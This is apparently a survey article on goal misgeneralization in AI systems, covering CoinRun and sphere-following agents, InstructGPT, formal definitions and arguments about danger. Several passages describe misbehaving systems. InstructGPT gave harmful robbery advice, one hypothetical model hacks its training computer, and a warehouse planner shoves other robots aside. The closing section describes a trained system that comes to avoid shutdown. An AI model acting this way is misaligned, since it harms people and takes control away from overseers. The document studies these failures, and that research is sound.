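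If the correct order of five spheres is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, an "anti-expert", a guide that takes the spheres in the wrong order, can go wrong at every step by visiting 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. No step on this route, including the return from 4 to 1, joins two neighbors in the correct cycle. An agent that follows the guide for two laps gets 1 point for the first sphere and loses 9 over the remaining visits, for a total of −8. This is why an agent that follows an anti-expert does worse than one that stands still or moves at random.

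The original project had already recorded this behavior, chiefly as evidence of successful copying, although its paper also lists a safety problem with the trained agent among the limitations. The researchers wanted to prove that information passed from the guide to the agent. In one run, the guide took a correct route for 900 steps and then a wrong one, and the agent kept following. In another, the guide took a wrong route and left halfway through, and the agent then repeated that route by itself. Over 1,000 trials with a correct guide, every complete cycle the agent made went in the direction the guide had shown, although the opposite direction would have earned just as much reward. These results are strong evidence of faithful copying, and they look like failures only when judged by the purpose the copying was meant to serve.

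Shah and colleagues describe the agent's goal as following the guide. The run in which the guide left suggests a slightly different goal, doing what the guide did, because the agent no longer had anyone to follow.

The case meets the requirements well, with one complication. The agent could observe its own reward, so it had evidence that something was wrong, and it kept all its skill at crossing the landscape and copying a route. But in one run of the original experiments, no guide ever appeared, and the agent couldn't solve the task. An agent that stopped trusting a bad guide would therefore probably not have found the right order either, so the agent's failure to visit the spheres correctly is partly a lack of skill. Its large losses are a better sign of the wrong goal, because it could have avoided them by doing nothing.

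### InstructGPT and the missing refusal

The other case that the team came across without designing it is also the one whose classification they doubted.

OpenAI's InstructGPT was a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the three steps of this training. First, about 40 contractors, called labelers, wrote examples of good responses for the model to imitate. Next, the labelers ranked several responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT to produce responses that scored well with the reward model. OpenAI considered a model aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless.

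InstructGPT nevertheless gave detailed answers to harmful questions, such as how best to rob a grocery store. It clearly retained its capabilities, and "be informative, even when that is harmful" describes its behavior well. Whether the feedback was correct remains uncertain.

There is good reason to think it wasn't. During training, the developers told labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user, but in the final evaluation they told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, "since this is what we really care about". The developers therefore knew that the design objective differed from the ideal one. They wrote that they let the model produce harmful responses on request and left the harder design decisions to later work. On this evidence, InstructGPT did what its feedback encouraged, which would make the case specification gaming.

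But the labelers' choices may have differed from their instructions. Shah's team asked the developers, who guessed that labelers' scores for these answers would have varied widely. The companion post therefore suggests asking whether the labelers would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the case is goal misgeneralization. Otherwise it is specification gaming.

The reward model shows how fine the line can be. The difference between the scores of two responses represents the log odds that a labeler prefers one to the other. If a fraction $p$ of labelers would prefer the harmful answer to a refusal, the reward model should ideally learn

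$$r(\text{answer}) - r(\text{refusal}) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The harmful answer scores about 0.41 higher with $p = 0.6$ and about 0.41 lower with $p = 0.4$, so the same behavior would move from one category to the other if eight of 40 labelers changed their views. Nobody measured $p$. Labelers agreed about 73 percent of the time overall, but only one person labeled most comparisons, to limit costs, so the data would seldom show where labelers disagreed. If none of the responses was a refusal, the rankings could not show what labelers thought of one.

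The test also leaves open whose judgment counts as the feedback. InstructGPT learned from the reward model, not directly from the labelers. Suppose most labelers would have preferred a refusal, but the reward model gave the harmful answer a higher score. This is goal misgeneralization by the companion post's test, but specification gaming by Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 account, which counts a learned reward model that generalizes badly as a misspecified reward.

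It is also doubtful that the example meets the requirement of a new situation. The developers mention requests for harmful responses as a conflict that could arise during training, so the model may already have been familiar with such requests.

Two milder faults of InstructGPT are easier to classify, if its developers guessed the causes correctly. First, the model hedged too much, even on questions with a fairly clear answer. The developers suspected that this was partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows, which would be a fault in the feedback. Second, the model accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. The developers suspected that few training prompts contained false premises, so the feedback may have been correct but not covered such cases. That would be closer to goal misgeneralization,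 although the model may have been bad at spotting false premises, which would be a capability failure.

The companion post predicts that such cases will become harder to classify as systems grow more complicated. To classify one, someone would have to collect and analyze all the feedback given in training, then work out what feedback people would have given to responses the system never produced.

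## Attempts to tell the two failures apart (2021 to 2026)

A complete record of the feedback would show whether the designers had rewarded the right thing, but not whether a failing system had lost its skill or was using it to pursue the wrong goal. In 2021, alongside their experiments, Koch and Langosco examined the definitions behind this distinction and argued that the two failures are the same, even though they look easy to tell apart in the warehouse robots, where one turns in circles and the other drives smoothly to dock 4.

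### How the definitions collapse

Hubinger had defined capability robustness as performing well on one's behavioral objective in new conditions. Formally, the behavioral objective is whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the system's behavior. If the recovery method assumes that the system always acts optimally, it has an easy answer for every system. For a policy $\pi$, it can return the reward

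$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

which pays 1 whenever the system does what it in fact does. The stalled robot earns the full reward for turning in circles, and a robot that drove off the loading ramp would earn the full reward for that. By this standard no system can perform badly on its own behavioral objective, so there are no capability failures.

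Measuring competence against the base objective instead doesn't separate the two failures either. By this standard, the stalled robot is incompetent because it delivers nothing. But a robot that turns in circles doesn't appear to be optimizing deliveries, so its behavioral objective also differs from the base objective. Every capability failure is then an objective failure too, which leaves only the objective axis, as under the other standard.

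Koch and Langosco considered a method for recovering an agent's objective that allows for the agent's mistakes. Suppose a robot always waits ten seconds before it passes a forklift. The method could infer that the robot is heading for dock 4 and either reacts slowly around forklifts or prefers to keep its distance from them. Koch and Langosco found it very unclear what should count as a bias and what as a strange preference. Restricting the method to a limited set of observations, such as the training runs, doesn't help, because many objectives fit those runs.

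### One behavior, several explanations

An earlier result about people had reached much the same difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an AI system could work out what people want by watching them. People make systematic mistakes, so the system has to infer their reward function and also their *planner*, the procedure that turns a reward function into behavior. A planner $p$ and a reward $R$ explain a policy $\pi$ if

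$$p(R) = \pi$$

Their first theorem states that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward, there is a planner that turns that reward into $\pi$. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$ meets the condition.

For the robot at the empty dock, this gives explanations like the ones below. Each fits everything the robot would do in any situation.

| The robot's goal | How it turns the goal into actions | What went wrong |
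|---|---|---|
| Reach dock 4 | Competently | The goal |
| Deliver parcels | It drives to dock 4 whatever its goal is | The capability |
| Stay away from dock 4 | It always picks the worst action for its goal | Both |
| Do exactly what it does | It picks whatever pays most at once | The goal |

More testing can't show which row is correct. Moving the yellow lamp may show that the robot heads for the dock and not the lamp, but the robot would make the same drive under all four rows. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, and the ambiguity remains. This makes it worse than the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, which an observer can reduce by watching an optimal agent in more environments.

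Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't justify rejecting the last three rows as contrived, as most people would. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Adding a line or two to a program for the policy produces a contrived explanation, so contrived explanations are about as short as an explanation can be. A realistic account of a person's wishes and biases would be longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward also turns any sensible account into an absurd one of nearly the same length, as in the third row.

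The result is partly informal because an account's length depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible account is a single character, and deciding which languages count as reasonable is an old unsolved problem. The argument also seems weaker for a robot than for a person. A person's biases take a long time to describe, but "take the shortest clear route to dock 4" is short, perhaps shorter than any other description of what the network does. Even then, the reversed account remains a problem because it is only a few characters longer.

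Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that no observation can supply. They add that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must share some normative assumptions.

A reader commenting on Mikulik's note about the two axes argued from this result that if nobody can split a policy into a planner and a reward, it is unclear why two axes should describe robustness better than one. Another commenter replied that the result only rules out splitting behavior without further assumptions, and that people routinely have further information. They can often tell whether someone failed through incompetence or because of different aims. With AI systems, they can also try different prompts or fine-tuning (a short extra round of training).

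The reply is good because the theorem concerns an observer who knows only the policy, and two networks with identical policies could still respond differently to an hour of extra training. However, interpreting the response requires an assumption. If the robot learns to fetch parcels from dock 9 within an hour, its engineers will probably conclude that it could already find parcels and had only been heading for the wrong place. A skeptic could say that it learned to find parcels during that hour.

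### Judging goals or judging generalization

Koch and Langosco associated the definitions that collapse with an *objective-focused* view of alignment, in which the main questions are what objective a system has and whether it is the right one. They contrasted this with a *generalization-focused* view, taken largely from Rohin Shah's talks and comments, in which the main question is how a system will behave in new conditions, and its goals matter only if they help predict that behavior.

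The two views define outer alignment differently. Suppose the quickest route to the packing table runs through the staff break room. On the objective-focused view, the delivery reward is not outer aligned, because a robot that maximized deliveries perfectly would sometimes drive through the break room. On the generalization-focused view, the reward is outer aligned if it produces good behavior in the training warehouse, where the break room may always have been locked. How the reward would have scored a situation that never came up in training has no effect on the network's weights. This view treats the rest of the problem, making sure the system behaves acceptably in all situations, as robustness.

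Even these two problems can be hard to tell apart. One reader asked about a model that, partway through training, hacks its training computer and does catastrophic things over the internet. This happens during training, but presumably not in a situation the designers meant to train on.

On the generalization-focused view, robustness failures lie on a spectrum, from a system that loses its competence to one that acts with full competence toward something nobody wants. Koch and Langosco thought this more accurate than a clean division, at least while nobody can see how a network represents its goals, but they kept the two names because the ends of the spectrum are so different. They acknowledged that their CoinRun agents could be described as having failed to learn the general capability of pursuing a coin, but found it more natural to say that the agents had learned to get past obstacles and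 were heading for the end of the level. Shah strongly preferred the generalization-focused view, but cautioned that the post was not independent evidence for it because its description of the view came from him.

The spectrum suits intermediate cases such as the Keys and Chests agent that tried to collect the keys displayed on its own screen. It also lets engineers count a failure without first deciding what goal the system was pursuing. But placing a failure on the spectrum requires judging how competent the behavior was, which depends on what the behavior was meant to achieve. The stalled robot belongs at the incompetent end only because people assume that turning in circles was not its goal. This assumption is reasonable, but it is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

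Koch and Langosco thought the objective-focused view would remain useful if systems plan toward goals they represent internally and researchers learn to read those goals. They also saw a risk that powerful systems would follow a complex mix of rules of thumb that worked in training. Describing such a system by its goals would do little to help predict its behavior outside training.

### Agents and devices

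In the 2022 version of the CoinRun paper, Langosco and colleagues replaced some of this judgment with a calculation. They borrowed a distinction that Orseau and two co-authors had drawn in 2018 between *agents*, which act toward a goal, and *devices*, which follow a fixed rule. The calculation compares how well each explains a *trajectory* $\tau$, the series of situations and actions in one run.

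$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\, \eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

$$p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\, \eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

For each goal $R$ on a list, the first line multiplies the probability that something pursuing that goal would produce the trajectory by the goal's prior weight $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$, then adds up the results. The second line does the same for every device $d$. Each sum is called a *mixture*.

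Under Definition 2.1 of the paper, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it gets low reward in the new conditions and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories there. The same calculation gives the probability of each goal given the trajectory, so it can suggest which goal the policy is pursuing.

#### The gridworld test

Langosco and colleagues computed both mixtures on a 20-by-20 board where a player moves up, down, left or right. Their list of goals contained "reach this square" for every accessible square and "reach the intended goal, wherever it is", all weighted equally. A simulated agent heads for its goal but sometimes makes a random move. A simulated device also makes random moves, but otherwise it reacts only to what is directly in front of it (an empty square, a wall, the start or the goal). A device can therefore follow a rule such as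 "turn left at walls" but can't aim for a distant square.

The team scripted four kinds of trajectory instead of training networks to produce them.

- *In-distribution*: the player takes the shortest path to the goal, which is in its usual place.
- *Goal misgeneralization*: the goal has moved, and the player takes the shortest path to its old place.
- *Capability failure*: the player has memorized one route and starts somewhere else. It moves at random for 50 steps, unless it happens to cross the route, which it then follows.
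- *Robust*: the player takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is.

The results are negative logarithms of the two mixtures, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

| Trajectory | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Reported probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
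| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the capability failure came from an agent is

$$\frac{e^{-72}}{e^{-72} + e^{-69}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{3}} \approx 0.047$$

The reported value is 0.0674, which implies that the two logarithms differ by about 2.6 instead of 3. Rounding to whole numbers could easily explain the discrepancy. For goal misgeneralization, the difference is 15.9 in the other direction, which makes an agent about 8 million times as likely as a device.

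The agent explanation does so well because a single goal explains a whole path. Choosing one of 400 squares as the goal adds a penalty of $\ln 400$, or about 6, however long the path is. Each unexplained move adds $\ln 4$, or about 1.4, so 15 of them add about 21. In the capability failure, 50 random moves would add about 69, the table's figure for a device. Neither explanation does much better than chance there, and the device explanation is favored by a factor of only about 20.

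#### What the calculation leaves to judgment

The mixtures distinguish a skillful policy from a broken one, but they classify both the robust policy and the misgeneralizing policy as agents, each with a reported probability of 0.9999. The original reward function separates these two by showing whether the policy went to the right place. Together, the mixtures and the reward function are enough to sort all four trajectories, which a delivery log can't do.

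It also avoids the collapse, but only because the researchers chose the lists of goals. They left out $R_\pi$, the reward for doing exactly what one does. If they had included it with enough weight, the random walker would also have passed as an agent. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the lists and their weights are the normative assumptions. These are sensible for a board game, where the plausible goals are places, but it is much harder to decide which goals to list for a system that answers questions or runs a company's accounts.

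A random walk is also easy to recognize as incompetence. Some agents in the 2017 lava world failed by walking into a wall until time ran out. Because every accessible square counts as a possible goal, a policy that goes to a corner and stays there might look as if it has reached its goal.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful prior weights for objectives are generally hard to find, and that the computation quickly becomes infeasible in large or complex environments. The most faithful way to get $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ would be to train a system on each goal $R$ and watch what it does, but this takes too many resources in practice. They also note that the division into agents and devices is restrictive. For example, a group of interacting agents doesn't fit naturally into it. For CoinRun, they relied on watching the agent and on tests such as the permeable wall.

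### What a system could quickly learn

Shah and colleagues call a model capable of a task in some setting if someone could tune it to do the task well there quickly compared with teaching the task from scratch. The tuning might be a better prompt or a small amount of further training. They say a goal fits the model's behavior if it is a task the model already does well without tuning.

Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires in the new setting. Langosco and colleagues' definition lacks this condition. Suppose a robot is meant to go to dock 9, which is at the top of a ramp it can't climb, and it drives expertly to dock 4 instead. This is goal misgeneralization by Langosco and colleagues' definition, but a capability failure by Shah and colleagues', because even a robot with the right goal would have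 failed.

The stricter definition identifies failures caused by the goal alone, but it could lead engineers to overlook a wrong goal. For example, if they fitted the robot with a stronger motor, it would still drive to dock 4.

#### The flight assistant

The definition is easiest to apply to a program whose goal is stored separately from its skill. Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that learns from a user's past choices which flights to book. It scores each flight by cost, number of stops and whether it flies at night, with a weight for each feature, and books the flight with the highest score. The user, Alice, has weights of $-1$, $-5$ and $-3$, so she dislikes expensive flights, stops and night flights.

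In both training examples, Alice chose the only nonstop flight. Many sets of weights explain this, including $1$, $-5$ and $2$, and the assistant happens to learn those. Suppose it then has to choose between two invented nonstop flights, a day flight at a cost of 3 and a night flight at a cost of 9. Alice's weights give scores of $-3$ and $-12$, so she would take the day flight. The assistant's weights give 3 and 11, so it books the expensive night flight.

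Here "quick tuning" can mean changing the three weights. The assistant is capable of booking what Alice wants, since someone only has to enter the weights that match her preferences, so its failure is goal misgeneralization. It would not be capable of choosing the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no feature that counts them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as quick tuning is a difficult question and that they made a simple assumption for the example.

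#### Applying the definition to CoinRun

A neural network has no three numbers to edit, so an experimenter would have to train it. Take the finished CoinRun agent that runs for the far right, train it further on levels with coins in random places, and count the steps until it collects 90 percent of them. Then put a new network through the same training. If the old agent needs 2 million steps and the new one 100 million, the old agent was capable of collecting displaced coins, and its original failure was goal misgeneralization. If they need about the same number, the old agent lacked the skill. (The numbers are invented.)

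A commenter's 2019 proposal also counted training steps, but someone had to infer a goal from the old system's behavior and train a new system on that goal. Quick tuning instead trains the old system on the intended goal, which its designers already know, so no one has to infer a goal.

Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and got a similar result to Langosco and colleagues. They also found that an agent trained with the coin at a random point in the last fifth of the level could later collect coins anywhere. Because this agent saw the coin in varied positions throughout training, its success shows that such a network can learn to pursue coins, but not that the original agent could have learned to do so quickly.

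The original agent would probably learn fairly fast, because it can already jump, climb and avoid enemies. But it might first have to learn to recognize coins in unfamiliar places. In the earlier analysis of a CoinRun network, no feature seemed to detect coins independently of their surroundings. The definition turns a question about goals into a measurement, but somebody still has to choose the threshold, and it would be unclear whether tuning that took 30 million steps was quick. Shah and colleagues call the definition provisional and hope for a better one.

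The agent that followed its guide to the wrong spheres shows the contrast more clearly. When Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which they count as a capability failure. A little training on upside-down images might well have fixed the problem, and then the agent would have been "capable" by their definition even while it was stuck. The case would still not be goal misgeneralization, because getting stuck doesn't fit any meaningful goal.

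### The mislabeled panda

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. A commenter on Mikulik's note offered an adversarial image of a panda as a case of capability failure without objective failure. The commenter argued that the network only classifies images and contains no mesa-optimizer whose objective could be wrong.

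Another reader asked why this was not an objective failure, if the objective is to classify pandas accurately. A third thought the fault lay in the training objective. The network learns to minimize its errors on ordinary images, partly by using *non-robust features*, patterns that help to identify ordinary images but that a small alteration can change. The training objective does not reward the network for ignoring these features.

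The first argument fails under the later definitions, because neither Langosco and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues require a mesa-optimizer. The third argument describes a gap in the training data more than an error in the feedback. The training labels were correct, and training on altered images with correct labels would have penalized the network for using these patterns. The remaining question is whether the network was skillfully using a proxy or had broken down.

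Shah and colleagues count some mistakes by image classifiers as goal misgeneralization. In one example, researchers trained a network to tell wolves from huskies, and every wolf picture in the training set had snow in it. The network labeled any animal in snow a wolf and any other a husky. Researchers can attribute the goal "detect snow" to the network because it predicts further mistakes that anyone can check, for instance by showing the network a photo of a husky in snow.

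The panda could be a similar case. The network may be competently detecting a pattern that the alteration added and that really does accompany some other animal in ordinary photographs. Or the alteration may have merely pushed the network into a region where its outputs are arbitrary, which would mean the network has broken down. The single wrong label fits both explanations, so to show that the network was detecting a real pattern, a researcher would have to identify the pattern and use it to predict how the network will label other pictures.

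Langosco and colleagues cite the debate over whether adversarial examples are "bugs or features" to explain why the distinction is difficult to draw for such networks. They prefer reinforcement learning because capability there roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works, and the goal corresponds to the reward function.

### A lemma about ambiguous training

In 2026, Friedl and colleagues started with two objectives, rather than inferring a goal from behavior, and asked whether training can guarantee that an agent pursues the right one. They represent an agent as a rule that supplies a policy for every possible change in its environment. In one of their examples, a capable system for answering weather questions learns that its wind gauge has jammed at zero, so it stops reporting "no wind" and estimates the wind from its other measurements. An agent is *robustly capable*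 on a set of conditions if its policy is optimal in all of them.

Let $U$ be the training objective and $\tilde{U}$ another objective. In the warehouse, $U$ could be deliveries and $\tilde{U}$ trips to dock 4. The lemma has three conditions.

1. Training is *ambiguous*: in every training condition, $U$ and $\tilde{U}$ have the same optimal policies.
2. The objectives *substantially diverge*: in some other condition, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ does very badly on $U$.
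3. Training is *indifferent*: it may produce any agent that is robustly capable on the training conditions with respect to $U$.

If all three hold, training may produce an agent whose goal misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent that pursues $\tilde{U}$ optimally in all conditions. With the parcels at dock 4, its policy is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ and therefore, by ambiguity, for $U$, so training may produce this agent. With the parcels at dock 9, its policy is still optimal for $\tilde{U}$, so by divergence it does very badly on $U$.

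The lemma makes the argument about dock 4 exact, but it doesn't give a probability. Its third condition leaves out inductive bias, which real training methods have, as the Maze agent's strong preference for color over shape showed. The lemma would not apply to a method that happened to favor parcels over places, but its designers would have to know about that bias before they could rely on it.

#### The definition behind the lemma

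Friedl and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent is robustly capable with respect to $U$ in training but, in new conditions, does very badly on $U$ while being robustly capable with respect to some other $\tilde{U}$. They conclude that this failure is not just a capability failure.

The definition is too strict to serve as a test for real systems because it requires optimal behavior. The CoinRun agent would not qualify, since it sometimes dies on its way to the right. The definition may also be too loose, because it puts no explicit limit on $\tilde{U}$. One could choose an objective that rewards deliveries when the parcels are at dock 4 and turning in circles when they are at dock 9. A stalled robot that had worked perfectly in training would be optimal for that objective, so Koch and Langosco's 2021 argument applies here too.

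This doesn't affect the lemma, which only has to show that a misgeneralizing agent is possible and can assume a suitable $\tilde{U}$. But engineers with a failed robot have to find $\tilde{U}$, and they need some reason to prefer "reach dock 4" to an objective made up to fit the robot's behavior.

#### Wrong answers from a capable system

Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to systems that answer questions. Suppose a system learns to judge whether computer code is correct, and a human engineer's labels are right throughout its training. Saying whether the code is correct then earns the same reward as saying what the engineer would say. The two goals call for different answers when the code has flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. A system could give the same wrong answer, that such code is correct, for either of two reasons. It may have missed the flaws, which is a capability failure,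 or it may have detected them and predicted the engineer's verdict, which is goal misgeneralization.

They describe conditions in which a wrong answer would show which failure had occurred. They assume that if a system has enough information and is capable enough, its best guess is always true. A false answer from such a system can't be an honest mistake, so it must come from what the system aims to say. Someone who could establish a system's competence independently could then infer a wrong goal from its errors. But this much competence is hard to establish when people can't answer the questions themselves.

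### Measures of goal-directedness

Comparing agents and devices is one way to measure *goal-directedness*, or how well pursuing some goal explains a system's behavior. Another approach, cited by Friedl and colleagues, is *Measuring goal-directedness* (2024) by MacDermott and colleagues, which uses diagrams of an agent and its environment in which the utility function is unknown. Such measures can help distinguish the stalled robot from the one that drives to dock 4. But as the gridworld results show, they can't identify goal misgeneralization by themselves, because a robot that fetches the parcels is just as goal-directed as one that drives to the empty dock.

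A goal-directedness score also doesn't predict what a system will do after the next change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt addressed this question in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025). According to Friedl and colleagues, they put bounds on what an agent will do outside its training conditions, but consider only proxies that remain statistically correlated with the real objective after the shift. Once the parcels have moved, going to dock 4 is no longer correlated with making a delivery, so the bounds don't appear to cover the robot at the empty dock.

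## Whether competence with the wrong goal is the greater danger (2021 to 2026)

The difficulty of telling the two failures apart matters more if one is much worse than the other. Langosco and colleagues write that goal misgeneralization might be the more dangerous failure, because a capable agent can use its skill to reach "arbitrarily bad states", while an agent that has lost its skill risks only accidents. Other researchers add that ordinary improvements can make a wrong goal more harmful, and that the skills of advanced systems will carry over to new situations better than their goals.

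### What an incomplete goal can cost

Langosco and colleagues support the phrase "arbitrarily bad" by citing a theorem from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). The paper models a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. The person's utility $U$ rises with every attribute. Resources are scarce, so the state of the world $s$ must satisfy a constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Once the robot has used up any slack in the constraint, it can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The robot maximizes its objective, which nobody ever changes.

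If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute that the objective omits will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could still trade a little more of an omitted attribute for one the objective includes, so it would not have settled.

This need not be a disaster, as an invented example shows. Suppose the warehouse managers care about delivery speed $v$ and aisle safety $a$, with $v + a \le 4$ and

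$$U = 2 - 2^{-v} - 2^{-a}$$

Each further unit of speed or safety is worth half as much as the one before. The robot's objective mentions only speed.

| Speed | Aisle safety | Utility to the managers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 8 | −4 | −14.00 |

At first the managers benefit, because they had little speed and plenty of safety. Between the last two rows, the extra speed adds about 0.01 to their utility and the lost safety subtracts 12. Their utility can fall without limit if safety can, but if safety can't fall below 0, the robot stops at the third row and leaves their utility where it started.

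Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this in general. For any fixed objective that rises with the attributes it mentions but omits at least one, the robot will end up at or below any given level of utility, however low, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This result holds exactly when, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns like those in the table are enough to meet this condition. The result doesn't depend on how the robot optimizes.

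The theorem strictly concerns a specification problem, because a designer writes the incomplete objective. But the proof doesn't depend on where the objective came from, so the result would also hold for a learned goal with the same properties. Many learned goals lack those properties. Being at dock 4, for example, is all-or-nothing, so a robot with that goal has no obvious reason to make the aisles more dangerous once it has parked there. "Collect as many keys as possible" is closer to the kind of goal the theorem covers. The theorem also describes optimization carried to its limit, which none of the agents in the 2021 and 2022 experiments approached. It therefore supports the claim that a competent system can reach very bad states, but provides little evidence about how often one would.

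A smaller mistake can also have serious consequences. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes a proxy reward that gives a little credit for something useful only as a means to the real goal. In its main example, reaching the real goal gives a large reward $M$ but commits the agent to a very long spell in an ordinary state. Staying in the intermediate state gives $M/20$ per time step on average. If, for illustration, each visit to the real goal took 1,000 time steps, it would yield about $M/1000$ per time step, a fiftieth as much. The agent that best serves this proxy therefore stays in the intermediate state. The reward is at fault here too, but a system that learned to value the means for its own sake, as the agent in Keys and Chests did with its keys, could make the same choice.

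Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways people can end up better off. One is to stop the robot from changing the attributes that its objective omits, which they admit would be hard if those attributes are many and unknown. The other is to keep revising the objective. If the robot wastes nothing, people can guarantee themselves an improvement by naming the attributes that currently matter most to them and switching to others before those come to matter more. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not hinder them when they step in.

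### When the system simply breaks

Capability failures can be more serious than Langosco and colleagues' phrase about accidents makes them sound. The agent in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* overloads a power grid because of a false belief, and the blackout would harm a hospital just as much if the cause were a wrong goal. How much harm a faulty system does depends mostly on what it controls. A warehouse robot that stalls is a nuisance, while a system that makes mistakes when steering a truck or setting drug doses could kill someone before anybody notices a fault.

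Shah and colleagues argue that coherent behavior can be significantly more harmful than random behavior because it can have a higher impact. Their agent that followed a misleading guide did worse than one that stood still, but this result depends on the game having no penalty for standing still. For a power grid controller, doing nothing at the wrong moment may be disastrous. Similarly, in the expected-value calculation for Mikulik's two axes, more competence always helped when a breakdown was at least as harmful as the wrong goal.

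A broken system causes harm by chance, and the harm usually stops when someone switches it off. A competent system with the wrong goal can cause the same harm repeatedly and work around obstacles, perhaps including the person trying to switch it off. The worst case is therefore worse for a wrong goal, at least in a system with enough skill and reach, though this matters much less in an accident that is over in two seconds.

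The total harm from each failure also depends on how often it occurs. The experiments of 2021 and 2022 can't establish those rates, so Shah and colleagues would like someone to vary features that stayed fixed during training and estimate what fraction lead to goal misgeneralization. They also propose studying how the failure changes with scale. Without such estimates, it is reasonable to say that competence with the wrong goal could do more harm in the worst case, but not that it is the greater danger in every system people use today.

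### A better map for a biased planner

When a system performs poorly, its makers normally respond by making it better at its job. Ngo and colleagues describe a two-part planner that shows how this could backfire. It predicts states with a learned transition model, $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, and rates them with a learned reward model, $p(r_t \mid s_t)$. Their example is PlaNet, an agent that generates many possible action sequences at each step, uses the transition model to predict where each would lead, estimates the total reward along the way, and uses these estimates to refine its plans.

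Suppose a warehouse robot plans this way and its reward model overrates dock 4. In the invented figures below, every plan would actually work 95 percent of the time.

| Plan | Value to the designers | Score from the reward model | Predicted chance, crude model | Predicted chance, accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver a parcel | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Park at dock 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
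| Shove other robots out of dock 4 and park there | −5 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The robot multiplies each plan's score by its predicted chance of success. With the crude transition model, the three plans come to 0.90, 0.75 and 0.30, so it delivers the parcel. With the accurate one, they come to 0.95, 1.43 and 2.85, so it shoves the other robots aside. The reward model is the same in both cases, and the robot behaved well at first only because it underestimated its chances of success with the plan it would have preferred.

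Ngo and colleagues conclude that interventions that usually improve generalization may be ineffective or harmful when a policy has the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports a real and similar case, though in a very simple world, in which a tree-chopping agent did damage only once it chopped well.

The argument applies only when an improvement reaches the system's transition model but not its reward model. Much of what engineers do affects both. More varied training gives both models new examples, and in CoinRun, displacing a few coins during training was enough to change what most agents pursued. It is also unclear whether a single network has such separate parts. Ngo and colleagues think such a network could plan toward goals that it represents implicitly, but they call the extent to which existing networks do so an important open question. Engineers have the most reason to worry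 if they respond to a failure by improving only the system's predictions, without asking whether the failure came from its goal.

### Whether skills carry further than goals

The planner's two models also differ in how readily experience exposes their errors. Trying the handle immediately reveals a false prediction about a locked door, but overvaluing dock 4 may never produce an unexpected result. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, based a general forecast on this difference.

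Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that questions such as what the environment is like have close to a single answer. He writes that "reality hits back" when a system has a wrong belief, because its predictions fail and training corrects whatever produced them. But many different goals are internally coherent, and training does not correct a goal that fits the training signal in the cases tried but departs from it elsewhere. He concludes that once capabilities begin to generalize far, they will generalize further than alignment.

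Soares argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that capabilities have an attractor, a state that many different starting points lead to. Many kinds of training teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because those lessons share a simple logical structure, just as the same arithmetic applies to counting apples and everything else. But the system's goals can vary freely, and nothing as strong pulls them toward what people want. Soares expects that a system will eventually begin to work well in areas far outside its training, including ones that allow it to reshape the world. He calls this a *sharp left turn* and predicts that the system's alignment will fail to generalize at the same time. A system trained in games to let its operators remove it might then start avoiding shutdown, because it now reasons well enough to see that shutdown would interfere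 with its goal.

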